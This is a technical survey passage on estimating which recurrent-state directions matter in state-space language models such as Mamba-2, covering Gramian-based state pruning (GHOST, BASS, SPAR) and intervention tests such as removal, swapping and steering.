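The window-specific set has an unfair advantage, as Bhattacharya acknowledges, because it is chosen from the same tokens on which it is scored. With half its modes removed in this way, the 130-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 11.84, better than the 12.38 of the complete model. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each window and scored the second half, this apparent improvement vanished:

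| Perplexity on the second half of each window | Mamba 130M | Mamba 790M |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 10.37 | 6.78 |
| Fixed set | 12.19 | 7.49 |
| Set chosen from the first half | 11.69 | 7.33 |
| Set chosen from the scored window | 10.14 | 6.60 |

The choice from the first half recovered only about a quarter of the possible gain in the smaller model and 18% in the larger.

A separate fixed set for each domain did much worse, recovering 2% to 6%, which is discouraging for clustering contexts by topic. A linear classifier could identify the domain from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy, but the set of important modes also changes within a text, over a few hundred tokens. Clusters based on the subspaces themselves might do better, though they would need to follow these changes and predict the next one.

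### Heads that keep their rank

In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues found much more stability in Qwen3-Next, a language model that mixes linear-attention layers with ordinary attention. Each linear-attention head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix as its state, and every token adds the product of a key vector and a value vector to it. They measured the matrix's rank by counting the singular values above 0.0001 times the largest. The rank climbed towards its limit of 128 in roughly half the heads and stayed low in the rest.

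A head's place in this division hardly changed. In most layers, the heads' ranks at distant points in a text, such as tokens 128 and 2,048, had a rank correlation above 0.90. The same heads had high rank on encyclopedia text, computer code and mathematical papers, even though the entries of the state matrices differed greatly. One exception was text that repeated the same characters or numbers in a loop, which lowered the ranks and made them oscillate in time with the repetition.

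Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the pattern must persist, but it relies on the false claim that once a head's rank stops growing, it never grows again. For example, the rank can go 1, 1, 2 if a text contains one token twice and then a different one. The case for stability therefore depends on the measurements, which come from a single model family.

High rank was also a poor guide to importance. Removing the high-rank heads from the instruction-tuned version lowered its accuracy at finding a fact in a long text from 93.8% to 90.6%, while removing the low-rank heads lowered it to 46.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, but in the version trained for longer reasoning, removing them lowered accuracy on the same task from 90.6% to 62.5%.

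### Stable rank, moving directions

These findings are compatible with Bhattacharya's because the directions in use can change while their number stays the same. In the two-unit example, W_o has eigenvalues of 1 and 0 in every context, so any measure of its rank is the same, but the visible direction in the rare contexts is perpendicular to the usual one. A subspace that fills all 128 dimensions of a state cannot change, although which directions within it are strong or weak still can.

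The two studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues compared the ranks of whole heads without tracking directions, while Bhattacharya kept the number of modes fixed and tracked which ones mattered. The Qwen3-Next study measures the rank of one stored state, which resembles the rank of W_c only if the values written along with the keys are fairly independent. Its main measure of stability over time also depends only on how the heads are ordered by rank, so it could stay the same even if all the ranks fell together. Its stability result is therefore compatible with the drops in effective state-size that Parnichkun and colleagues saw at separator tokens.

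Shang and colleagues measured both strengths and directions in Mamba-2 with different samples of text. They estimated W_c by averaging the outer products of the write vectors, and W_o by averaging those of the read vectors. In the first layer, the three leading values were 6.21, 0.24 and 0.075 with one sample and 5.83, 0.22 and 0.072 with another, but the angles between the corresponding subspaces reached about 85° among the weaker directions. The leading 64-dimensional subspaces overlapped by 0.76 to 0.91, measured as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, compared with 0.50 for random subspaces.

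All of these samples came from the same collection of encyclopedia articles, so little of this movement can be due to a change of subject. The weaker values are nearly equal, so a small sampling error is enough to rotate their directions, as with the scores of 1.01 and 0.99 earlier. A large angle between prose and code would therefore mean little unless the experimenter also knows how large the angle is when only the sampling differs.

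Comparing two halves of one window is an imperfect baseline for sampling error, because the important modes change over a few hundred tokens. If W_o is estimated from random output combinations, repeating the same run with new random signs gives a cleaner baseline. The hidden states and Jacobians are identical in both runs, so any angle between the two estimates is sampling error.

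## What have Gramian estimates shown about trained state-space models?

Sampling error of this kind disappears when a layer's coefficients are the same for every input, as in structured state-space (S4) models and their early successors. Training fixes A, B and C in these layers, so solving the two linear matrix equations gives both Gramians from the weights alone. In selective models such as Mamba-2, the coefficients depend on the input text, so researchers have to estimate the Gramians. Most of this work aims to shrink the state, so researchers test a subspace by deleting everything outside it and measuring how much worse the model performs.

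### Layers with fixed coefficients

Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, applied balanced truncation to trained S4 models and then retrained the smaller models. On the Long Range Arena, a set of benchmark tasks with long sequences, the retrained models were more accurate than models trained from the standard starting weights, even with fewer parameters. The truncated layers were therefore a good starting point, but retraining could change every direction, so the result doesn't show that the directions kept by truncation were enough by themselves.

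Without retraining, truncation can ruin a model. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that the Hankel singular values of normally trained layers fall slowly, because ordinary training doesn't encourage a compact state. They added the sum of these values to the training loss, which pushes the small ones towards zero. They also built A from two-by-two rotation blocks, which reduces the computation for each Gramian from order n³ to order n². The table shows accuracy after balanced truncation removed 60% or 80% of the state.

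| Task | State size | Ordinary training, 60% / 80% removed | With the penalty, 60% / 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small greyscale photographs, ten classes | 384 | 71% / 21% | 82% / 81% |
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 128 | 91% / 11% | 99% / 99% |
| Film reviews, two classes | 192 | 71% / 51% | 87% / 87% |
| Is there a path between two points? | 256 | 60% / 50% | 66% / 51% |
| The same with larger images | 256 | 56% / 50% | 88% / 54% |

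The penalty made the first three tasks almost insensitive to truncation. On the two path tasks, accuracy still fell to about chance when truncation removed 80% of the state dimensions, so a penalty can't make every task fit in a small state. It also can't help an already trained model, because changing coordinates doesn't change the Hankel singular values.

Chahine and colleagues shrink the state during training instead. On most tasks they stop at four points in the first tenth of training, compute each layer's Hankel singular values, keep the fewest directions whose values add up to a chosen share of the total, and continue training the smaller layer. On photographs, this cut the state from 384 dimensions to an average of 57 and reached 84.4% accuracy. A model trained at that size from the start reached 78.2%, and the full model 86.5%. On handwritten digits, a state cut from 256 dimensions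 to 13 reached 95.9%, compared with 92.6% for a model that started small. On three of the other four tasks, truncation helped little because models that started small did about as well.

The method assumes that directions that are weak early in training stay weak. Weyl's inequality limits how far a Hankel singular value can move in one training step, but it doesn't rule out a slow rise over thousands of steps. Chahine and colleagues tracked the values and found that their order soon settled and rarely changed afterwards. They also tried a penalty on the Hankel singular values, which made training about 16 times slower than training the full model and lowered accuracy on digits. Schwerdtner and colleagues used a different architecture and a faster algorithm, so the two studies don't settle how much the penalty slows training or lowers accuracy.

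A simpler method scores each state entry separately. In a layer with diagonal A, let λ be the fraction of its value that an entry keeps at each step, b the weights that write to it and c the weights that read it. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, give the entry the score

‖c‖² ‖b‖² / (1 − |λ|²)

Each entry's score is the total squared output that follows a unit pulse through that entry alone. In the three-direction example, it is 5.26 for h₁ and zero for h₂ and h₃. Deleting the lowest-scoring entries removed 60.8% of the state on average and lowered accuracy by 0.29%, with no retraining. That seems to conflict with the slow decline that Schwerdtner and colleagues found, but averages over tasks can hide large differences. In their comparison, an older pruning method that removed 60% of the state kept 88% accuracy on film reviews but only 63% on photographs.

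### Scoring the columns of Mamba-2's state

Each head of a Mamba-2 layer updates and reads its table H with

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x_t B_tᵀ,  y_t = H_t C_t

(leaving out a term that bypasses the state). Here x_t is a vector of 64 values to store, B_t and C_t are the write and read vectors with 128 entries each, and a_t is a single number between 0 and 1. Shrinking the state means keeping fewer than 128 columns. GHOST, the pruning method of Menezes and Kyrillidis, chooses the columns as follows:

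1. Run a layer on 128 passages of encyclopedia text and record H_t and C_t at every step.
2. For each column, add up its squared entries and multiply the result by the square of the matching entry of C_t.
3. Sum these products over all steps, all passages and all heads that share the same read vector.
4. Delete the columns with the lowest totals by setting the weights that write and read them to zero.
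5. Run the pruned layer again and pass its new outputs to the next layer, so that later scores reflect earlier deletions.

The squared state stands in for W_c and the squared read vector for W_o. Deleting half the columns, chosen by score, raised the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 13.17 to 14.23. The increase was 0.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 3.2 for the 130-million-parameter model, the smallest. Deleting half the columns at random raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity to 17.77, so much of the state is dispensable even without careful selection. Deleting the columns with the smallest weights was worse than random, at 29.34. Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between the size of a column's weights and its score in use, which is a good argument for measuring responses instead of reading the weights.

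The GHOST paper also reports that the method generalises well beyond the calibration text, but part of this evidence is weak. On elementary mathematics questions, the pruned model scored 25.7% and the complete model 21.4%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Rotating the state before cutting it

A column is only one direction in a 128-dimensional space, and the directions that matter may be mixtures of columns. BASS, the method of Shang and colleagues, therefore uses the full matrices. Averaging B_tB_tᵀ over four passages of 1,024 tokens gives W_c, and averaging C_tC_tᵀ gives W_o. With the factors W_c = L_cL_cᵀ and W_o = L_oL_oᵀ, the singular value decomposition

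L_oᵀL_c = UΣVᵀ

gives estimated Hankel singular values on the diagonal of Σ. BASS keeps the directions spanned by the first r columns of L_cV. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for them, the smaller layer stores HQ, writes with QᵀB_t and reads with QᵀC_t.

This works because a_t multiplies the whole table. Suppose the retained direction is the diagonal between two columns, and a row of the table holds (1, 1) in them. Multiplying both entries by 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.9), which is still on the diagonal. Multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.5, as the first version of Mamba might, would give (0.9, 0.5), which is off the diagonal. Updating the small state would then require information that the projection had discarded. In Mamba-2, the small state always equals the projection of the original state, as long as the layer's inputs are the same, and with r = 128 the model's outputs don't change.

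BASS follows balanced truncation in choosing the subspace, but not entirely in projecting onto it. Balanced truncation needs two sets of directions, Ψ and Φ, while BASS uses Q in place of each. Ma, Ahuja and Rowley found that a similar substitution made their fluid models worse. Using Ψ and Φ would be just as compatible with Mamba-2's recurrence.

SPAR, the second part of the method, divides a fixed number of dimensions among the layers. It starts every layer at a minimum size and repeatedly gives one more dimension to the layer whose next squared Hankel singular value is largest. The table shows averages over five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Recall is the accuracy in repeating a five-digit number planted in a 512-token text, as a share of the complete model's accuracy.

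| Method | Perplexity rise, half the state kept | Perplexity rise, a quarter kept | Recall, half kept | Recall, a quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 1.6 | 111 | 67% | 1% |
| BASS, equal sizes | 0.8 | 3.0 | 69% | 5% |
| BASS with SPAR | 0.3 | 1.3 | 97% | 77% |

GHOST's average perplexity rise of 111 comes mostly from one model, whose perplexity went from 18 to 460. When Shang and colleagues used their own code to rank columns by a very similar score, the average rise was 19. The comparison with half the state removed is more reliable, and in it the rotation and the division among layers each account for a substantial part of the improvement.

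Combining the two Gramians helped less than the rotation did. In the 130-million-parameter model, halving the state using BASS with equal sizes raised perplexity by 7.2%. Keeping only the leading directions of W_c raised it by 7.4%, only those of W_o by 10.0%, and random directions by 79%. With a quarter of the state kept, the increases were 25% for BASS, 29% for W_c alone and 35% for W_o alone, so using both Gramians matters more as the state gets smaller.

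The results also depend on the calibration text. At a quarter of the state, the smallest model's degradation was 25% with the standard passages, 33% with passages from elsewhere in the same encyclopedia collection, and 35% with passages of 128 tokens. As a check, Shang and colleagues also calibrated on the same text they used for scoring, and the degradation fell to 14%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model at half the state, it fell from 5% to 1%. A subspace fitted to the text being scored can therefore do much better than one fitted to similar text, which agrees with Bhattacharya's finding that the important parts of the state change from window to window.

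### Why the largest direction in the state can mislead

Shang and colleagues also measured how the state's energy (its squared size) divides among directions. In the typical head of each model, one direction held 87% to 93% of the energy. The estimated Hankel singular values were much less concentrated, and in the typical layer it took eight directions to hold 86% to 90% of the sum of their squares. Shang and colleagues describe the output's energy as spread over an order of magnitude more directions than the state's. These figures roughly support that description, although they come from averaged write and read vectors, not recorded outputs.

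The dominant direction is close to the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine of 0.88 to 0.95. A slowly decaying state accumulates more energy along such a direction because repeated writes along it add up, while varying writes partly cancel. Suppose each write has a fixed part and an equally large random part, and the state keeps 0.99 of its value per step. The fixed part builds up to 100 times its size in a single write, or 10,000 times its energy, while the energy of the random part grows only about 50-fold. The state then has about 200 times as much energy from the fixed part as from the random part.

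This direction works as a running average, which can summarise a text but can't record which value belongs to which key. Keeping enough principal components to explain 90% of the state's energy would often retain this direction and little else. Subtracting the average state first helps only where the state is similar in every text. The cosine between states from different texts was up to 0.99 in some early layers, but averaged only 0.3 to 0.4 over all layers.

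A head dominated by one direction can still have a high numerical rank. The ranks in the Qwen3-Next study, for example, can include directions that carry almost no energy.

The deletion experiments only partly support the warning about energy. When Shang and colleagues kept the quarter of the columns with the most energy, perplexity was lower than with the output-aware column score in three of the five models. In the 370-million-parameter model, it was 24 with energy and 63 with the output-aware score. Menezes and Kyrillidis found that energy alone did worse than their score, but with half the columns deleted the difference was small (14.56 versus 14.23). Energy alone failed badly only with 90% deleted, when perplexity reached 2,158, compared with 25 for their score. These tests rank single columns, and the rotated alternatives that Shang and colleagues report used W_c, W_o or random directions.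 Neither directly tests principal components of the state, so the case against them rests on the geometry.

### What same-step reading leaves out

GHOST and BASS use only the current step's read vector, whereas the observability Gramian W_o also sums over all later steps. Menezes and Kyrillidis argue that the current step's term dominates because decay makes the contribution of later outputs shrink exponentially.

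If the read vector and the decay factor a are constant, the first term makes up a fraction 1 − a² of the sum, which is 75% for a = 0.5, 19% for a = 0.9, and 2% for a = 0.99. Decay keeps the sum finite, but the first term dominates only in heads with fast decay, which are the least interesting for a study of memory.

The structure of Mamba-2 provides a better defence of BASS's omission of the factor 1/(1 − a²), where a is the decay factor. All columns in a head share the same a, so under steady reading the missing factor is the same for every direction and doesn't change their order. The omission matters when a method compares heads or layers, as SPAR does. For example, BASS estimates the same Hankel singular values for two layers with identical write and read vectors. If one layer has a decay factor of 0.99 and the other 0.5, the first layer's true values are 38 times as large.

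GHOST's score can be justified for deletion without an argument about decay. Menezes and Kyrillidis show that a column's total score is proportional to the squared change in the layer's readout over the whole text when only that column is deleted. If the model stores a name now and reads it 100 steps later, the score counts it at the later step. For an edit, however, the experimenter needs to know the effect from the moment of the edit onwards. Suppose the read vector gives the name's column a weight of 0 until the later step and a weight of 1 at that step. At the moment of storage, the column's same-step score is zero, while its W_o score is 0.13 with a = 0.99.

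Compression also raises perplexity more on longer texts. With the smallest model's state halved, GHOST raised perplexity by 7% on texts of 128 tokens and by 15% on texts of 2,048. The increases for BASS with equal sizes were 4% and 9%. Both methods evidently discard something needed for long texts, but we can't tell from these figures whether same-step scoring is the cause.

### Scores for tokens and image patches

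Another line of work includes later outputs but scores inputs instead of state directions. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, define the influence of input k on a Mamba layer as

Σ_j ‖C_j A_{j−1} … A_{k+1} B_k‖, for all steps j from k onwards

where the product of A matrices is absent for the first two steps. Each term is the size of one entry in the table T that effective state-size uses, so this score also leaves out the effect of an input on the coefficients.

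Mabrok and Zafari first measured each patch's influence on the final state. High scores collected in the corners of the images, where the scans start and end, because the influence of earlier patches had decayed. The classifier uses the average of all outputs, so they changed the target to that average. On mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, the new scores were spread out in early layers and concentrated on fewer patches in later ones. Mabrok and Zafari judged by eye that these patches matched what doctors look at. They also derived a faster version from the controllability Gramian but did not use it in their experiments.

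*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* applies the score to three Mamba language models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Scores were higher in the larger models, and 6 to 11 times higher in late layers than in early ones. The paper treats the score as a proxy for capacity, but three models of two sizes can't establish a scaling law. The abstract and results also conflict on two findings. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, while the results report more influence for early tokens. The abstract also reports that only one model ranked content words above function words, while the results report that all three did.

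Early tokens score higher partly because of the formula, since they have more later outputs to affect. With constant coefficients and a decay factor of 0.9, the first of 50 tokens scores about 11 times as high as the last. The language version also adds absolute values across state entries, so two entries that contribute 1 and −1 score 2 even though they cancel out in the output. The six experiments test how the score varies with factors such as prompts, layers and typing errors, but they don't compare it with how much altering a token changes the output. The score therefore describes the coefficients, but it hasn't been tested as a predictor of that change.

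### Small perplexity costs and large recall losses

Predicting ordinary text rarely requires recall, so perplexity may barely rise when a model loses this ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a precise detail from much earlier, and compression lowers the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.00001. Perplexity then rises by only 1.1%.

Shang and colleagues report cases in which reducing the state hurt recall much more than perplexity. With a quarter of the state kept in every layer, the 780-million-parameter model's perplexity rose by 9%, from 14.8 to 16.1, while its recall of five-digit numbers fell from 93% to zero. With half the state kept, the 130-million-parameter model's perplexity rose by 7%, and its recall fell from 76% to 26%.

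The loss came from a few layers. In the smallest model, cutting a single layer to eight dimensions reduced recall by 67, 45 and 34 percentage points for three of the 24 layers, and by at most five for any other. The Hankel singular values of these three layers fall unusually slowly. Without using any recall data, SPAR gave them 98, 80 and 69 dimensions, compared with an average of 32. Randomly reassigning the same sizes to different layers left recall at 3% or less in all five models. This is some of the best evidence that Gramian estimates can locate something a trained model uses, even with the shortcut in W_o, though the evidence is stronger for the spectra of whole layers than for any particular direction within them.

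Protecting one ability can also damage another. A variant of SPAR reserves dimensions for the layers that matter most for predicting the last word of a passage. With the state reduced to a quarter of its size, this variant raised the smallest model's accuracy on that task from 22% to 35%, but recall of digits fell from 43% to zero. The directions that store digits would have looked irrelevant if last-word prediction had been the only test.

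Performance may also drop only slightly because other directions compensate for the deleted ones, in which case editing a deleted direction in the complete model could still change the output. Deletion also can't reveal a direction such as h₃ in the three-direction example, because ordinary inputs already leave it at zero.

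## How can an estimated subspace be tested by intervention?

A more direct test than truncation is to edit the state at one moment, along directions chosen in advance, and compare the resulting change in the output with the change predicted from the estimated subspace.

### An edit inside the subspace and an equal one outside it

Let the r columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for the estimated observability subspace. The test uses runs that were left out of the estimate, preferably on different texts.

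1. Choose a moment τ in each held-out run and store the full state, the later inputs and the later outputs.
2. Draw a random vector z. Its part inside the subspace is QQᵀz, and the remainder, z − QQᵀz, lies in the complement. Scale both parts to the same length.
3. Add each part to the stored state, with both signs, run on for all T steps with the stored inputs and record the change in every output.
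4. Repeat this with random subspaces of r dimensions in place of the estimated one.
5. Compute two linear predictions for each edit, one from the estimated Gramian and one from a Jacobian-vector product on the held-out run itself.
6. Repeat the test for a range of sizes, from the smallest that rounding error permits to the typical distance between two natural states.

The two linear predictions help explain a failure. If the Jacobian-vector product predicts the response but the estimated Gramian doesn't, the estimate doesn't apply to this run. If neither does, the edit is too large for the linear approximation to hold.

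Matching edits by length is harder when some entries of the state are much larger than others. In the residual stream of Mamba-2, Wang and Reid found one coordinate whose typical size was 128 times the median. Deleting it removed 85% of the squared length on average, and the model then gave none of the 37 answers it had got right before. A control for removal should therefore remove as much squared length as the test does, which may require removing more directions than the test.

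### One counterexample is enough

If a direction is observable, editing the state along it should change some output. The claim that a subspace is unobservable is much stronger, because it means that no small edit within the subspace will change any output on that run and within that horizon, so a single such edit that does change an output refutes it.

An estimated subspace usually omits some weak directions, so a small edit in its complement may still change the outputs. By the earlier bound, the change should be at most the edit's length times the sum of the largest omitted singular value and the measurement error ‖E‖. Only a larger change counts as a counterexample. If one occurs on a held-out run, the original measurement may still be correct for its own run, but the subspace does not carry over to the held-out run.

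Random edits are a poor way to find counterexamples. Suppose a state has 1,000 entries and ten equally visible directions, each with a score of 1, and the estimate misses one of them. A random unit edit in the complement has an average score of about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a random unit edit anywhere in the state, so the complement appears to pass the test even though it contains a direction as visible as the nine in the estimate.

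The experimenter can find the missed direction much faster with gradients. The experimenter backpropagates random combinations of outputs through the held-out run, subtracts the part of each gradient that lies in the estimated subspace, and edits the state along the remainder. In this example, the remainder points exactly along the missed direction. The experimenter should then try finite edits, because a gradient can't show an effect that appears only when an edit is large enough to open a closed gate. Even if the search finds nothing, a direction outside the estimated subspace may still affect the output in rare contexts.

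### Removing, resampling and swapping

Adding a perturbation to the state is the most direct test of observability. The other common interventions replace part of the state, so their effect also depends on what the state already contains.

| Edit | What a clear effect shows | What no effect can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Add a kick | The direction is visible | It is invisible at this size and on this run |
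| Remove the component by setting it to zero or its average | The present value matters, or the replacement is unnatural | The value was already close to the replacement, or something compensates |
| Resample the component from a random other run | Differences between runs along this direction matter | The component hardly varies, or something compensates |
| Swap in the component from a run that differs in one known way | The edit can produce the effect of that difference | The difference is stored elsewhere, or in several places |

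If the runs in the three-direction example start from rest, h₃ is zero in every run, so removal, resampling and swapping all miss it and only the kick detects it.

Setting a component to zero can create an unnatural state if its usual values lie between, say, 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing it with its average is less extreme, and resampling uses only values that the network has produced, but either replacement value may never occur with the rest of the state.

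A removal test also needs a strict criterion for what counts as an effect. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, set candidate activation subspaces of a small Mamba model to zero and selected 668 of 768. They amplified the selected subspaces, including some whose removal changed accuracy by less than 2% in either direction, so selection is weak evidence that the model needed a subspace. Amplification improved results by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks, which shows that it had an effect but not which of the 668 subspaces mattered.

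Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if all of the input's influence on the output passes through a set of states, swapping the whole set reproduces the source run's output. In a recurrent network, the full state at τ is such a set if both runs receive the same inputs from τ onwards, so swapping it should reproduce the source run's output exactly. If it doesn't, the code probably omits part of the state, such as an LSTM's cell state or the recent inputs held by Mamba's short convolution.

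The full swap can also be used to test an estimated subspace. To first order, swapping only the part inside a correct observability subspace should have the same effect as the full swap, and swapping the complement should have no effect. If the two parts have large opposing effects, the estimate has split a direction that should lie entirely in one of them. In the first section's example, where two runs differ only in h₂ by d, swapping along the diagonal between h₂ and h₃ changes the output by d/2, swapping everything else changes it by −d/2, and the full swap leaves it unchanged.

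### Operative dimensions: removing directions from the weights

In an early study, *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) removed directions from the weight matrix instead of the state. They trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks: adding up over time whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal indicated, and producing a sine wave of a given frequency.

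At many states along the network's usual paths, they looked for the direction whose removal from the recurrent weights W most changed the next state. They then combined these local directions with a singular value decomposition. For directions in the column space of W, which describe what the recurrent weights contribute to the state, removing a unit vector a changes the recurrent input Wr by a(aᵀWr), where r is the vector of unit activities. This change is largest when a points along Wr, so for these directions the method amounts to a principal component analysis of the recurrent input without subtracting the mean.

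Krause and colleagues rebuilt the weight matrix from the leading directions alone and counted how many the network needed to keep its task error to at most four times that of the complete network.

| Directions kept | Context task | Sine wave task |
|---|---|---|
| Operative, column space | 15 | 29 |
| Operative, row space | 27 | 41 |
| Leading singular vectors of W, one example network each | 88 | 86 |

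The test shows that the operative directions are sufficient, and that a direction's size in the weights poorly predicts its importance. Adding directions one at a time can also mislead. In one network, going from 60 singular vectors to 61 made performance much worse, because a small change near the start of a trial sent the network to the wrong one of two answers.

As a control, Krause and colleagues also varied where in the state space they derived the directions. Directions derived from random points worked much worse than those derived from states the network visits. Directions from one context supported the task poorly in the other, but directions from trials with one answer worked fairly well for trials with the other answer.

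These directions are not an observability subspace, because the score measures the change in the next state whether or not that change affects the output, and because editing the weights affects every step of every run. The column directions are closer to a controllability subspace, since they describe what the network writes to its state on ordinary trials.

### Randomising part of a policy's memory

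*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to the hidden state of a GRU that controlled an agent in 10-by-10 mazes. The agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. The GRU kept its hidden state when the agent returned to the start, so it could learn a maze over repeated attempts. Once it had learned the maze, its hidden state settled into a repeating cycle.

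Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of hidden units that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. They then started the agent with a hidden state from a run in which it had already settled on an efficient path, either intact or partly replaced by random values, and measured how long it took to settle in the new run.

| Starting hidden state | Most common time to settle |
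|---|---|
| No memory | About 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled run | About 50 steps |
| Most correlated dimensions kept, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| Most correlated dimensions random, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

Testing both the correlated dimensions and the remaining ones gives much stronger evidence than a removal test alone. The correlated dimensions were enough to preserve the benefit, and the others couldn't replace them. However, none of the four conditions used a random subspace of the same size, so we can't tell how the chosen subspace compares with a random one.

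Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining dimensions are causally irrelevant to the task, but these dimensions may still be observable. An edit could change several action probabilities without noticeably changing the time to settle. The agent's actions also change what it sees next, whereas the definition of observability holds later inputs fixed. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state or the agent's position, the hidden state soon returned to its cycle, so an experimenter who recorded only late behaviour could miss an effect. Recording every action probability while replaying the same observations would test observability directly.

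### Steering Mamba's answers through its state

Wang and Reid compared reading, steering and removal in the same Mamba model. They read and edited the recurrent state using directions from the Jacobian lens, which averages gradients. The lens was good at reading intermediate concepts. On two-step reasoning questions, the state lens for Mamba-2 scored 0.557 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.475 for the residual-stream lens. On arithmetic, it scored 0.795 compared with 0.460.

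In the simplest steering test, the experimenters prompted the model to name, for example, a country. If the model was about to answer "Canada", they moved the state from the direction for Canada towards the direction for Brazil, at every position of the prompt and in the middle half of the layers. A trial succeeded if "Brazil" entered the model's top five predictions.

| Edit to Mamba-2's recurrent state alone | Successes in 335 trials |
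|---|---|
| Towards the target word | 258 |
| The same edit reversed | 0 |
| Random directions of matched size, three attempts | 0, 0 and 0 |
| Towards the target word, with a much smaller fixed size | 49 |

Some of the best evidence comes from the smallest edits, which improved the target word's rank in 332 of the 335 trials and worsened it in none. Changes along these directions therefore clearly affect the output, and the effect doesn't depend on pushing the state far from its usual range.

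The second test edited a concept that the model had to use in a further step. For example, if the model represents Brazil while answering a question about a country's language, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to "Spanish". Steering the state produced the requested answer in 2 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 without an edit. In ten trials, the model named the edited concept itself. The unedited model answered 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so many of the trials may have been too hard for it, but the contrast with the first test is still large.

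The difference is less surprising given how the lens works. Its directions come from gradients of the final layer, so moving the state along a word's direction should make the model more likely to produce that word. Success confirms that the direction is observable, but doesn't show that later reasoning steps use that direction to obtain the concept.

Wang and Reid removed up to ten readable directions from the state in each of 33 layers, and all 37 initially correct answers stayed correct. Changing the state along these directions can change the output, but those answers didn't depend on the values removed. Each layer's state has more than 600,000 entries, so other directions could easily hold the same information, as could the residual stream.

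Large edits can also interfere with one another. In Mamba-3, a newer model, steering the state alone produced the requested two-step answer in 16 of 90 trials, but steering the state and the residual stream together produced it in none.

### Do unnatural edits wake dormant pathways?

A swap can act along a direction that combines a part that varies but has no effect with a part that has an effect but doesn't normally vary. Makelov and colleagues call the result an illusion and propose two checks. In the first, the experimenter removes the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeats the swap. If the effect largely disappears, the ignored part was supplying the variation. The second compares how much the two parts vary over ordinary data.

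They applied the first check to three directions in GPT-2 Small. An effect of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers one of the two names over the other, and a larger effect means that its preference is reversed.

| Direction swapped | Effect | Effect without the ignored part | Effect of swapping the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one layer, trained | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
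| Residual stream, trained | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |
| Residual stream, from a gradient | 111.5% | 106.5% | 123.6% |

The two residual-stream directions pass the test, and the direction inside the layer fails. For a recurrent state, the natural equivalent is to project the direction onto the estimated observability subspace before swapping, because the next layer's weights alone don't show which information will affect later outputs.

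Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the failure, in which the layer contains two genuine pathways whose effects normally cancel and the swap separates them. They consider this unlikely because similar directions should exist in nearly every such layer between two communicating parts of a model. The mathematics of a single swap is consistent with both this explanation and the dormant-pathway one.

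Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a partial explanation that doesn't depend on either reading. Suppose two runs' states differ by (1, 0) and the gradient of the output is (1, 1). Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the line midway between the difference and the gradient changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out the perpendicular component, which would change the output by −0.207. Training a method to maximise the effect will produce this line, even though the input never changes the state's second entry.

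One test used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping in the state's component along it from another run makes the model answer as it did in that run. In a small language model judging film reviews, the usual training objective found a direction in the last state that had three times the effect of swapping the whole state. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole swap instead brought the result close to that target across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

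The leading directions of W_o are computed from gradients, so they are not selected for a large swap effect. Makelov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their trained residual-stream direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, and their gradient direction did not.

Activating a dormant pathway confirms that a direction is observable, since h₃ does affect the output, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally uses that direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes harmless departures from natural states, which later computation ignores, from potentially harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways. For small edits, only the part of the departure inside the observability subspace needs to look natural.

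### Compensation and redundant sets

Removing a direction can leave the output unchanged because another part of the network compensates. If it compensates for even tiny changes, the direction is unobservable by definition, because W_o measures the total effect after all later adjustments. If it compensates only for large changes, a small perturbation will change the output, while complete removal will change it little or not at all. An experimenter can look for compensation by holding other components at their original values, or by removing several components together.

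In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found signs of such redundancy in Mamba-2. They studied heads whose step size, which controls how strongly a token writes to the state, rises at the token that starts a text. One set contained heads that responded to that token and to no other type tested, and the other contained the heads that responded to it most strongly. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 belonged to both.

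Each set's output was switched off, and the resulting rise in prediction loss was compared with the rise from switching off random sets of the same size. The loss is in nats, and an increase of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

| Heads switched off | First eight tokens | Predicting line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Strongest responders | 2.40 | 7.34 |
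| Specialists without the shared 13 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Strongest responders without the shared 13 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

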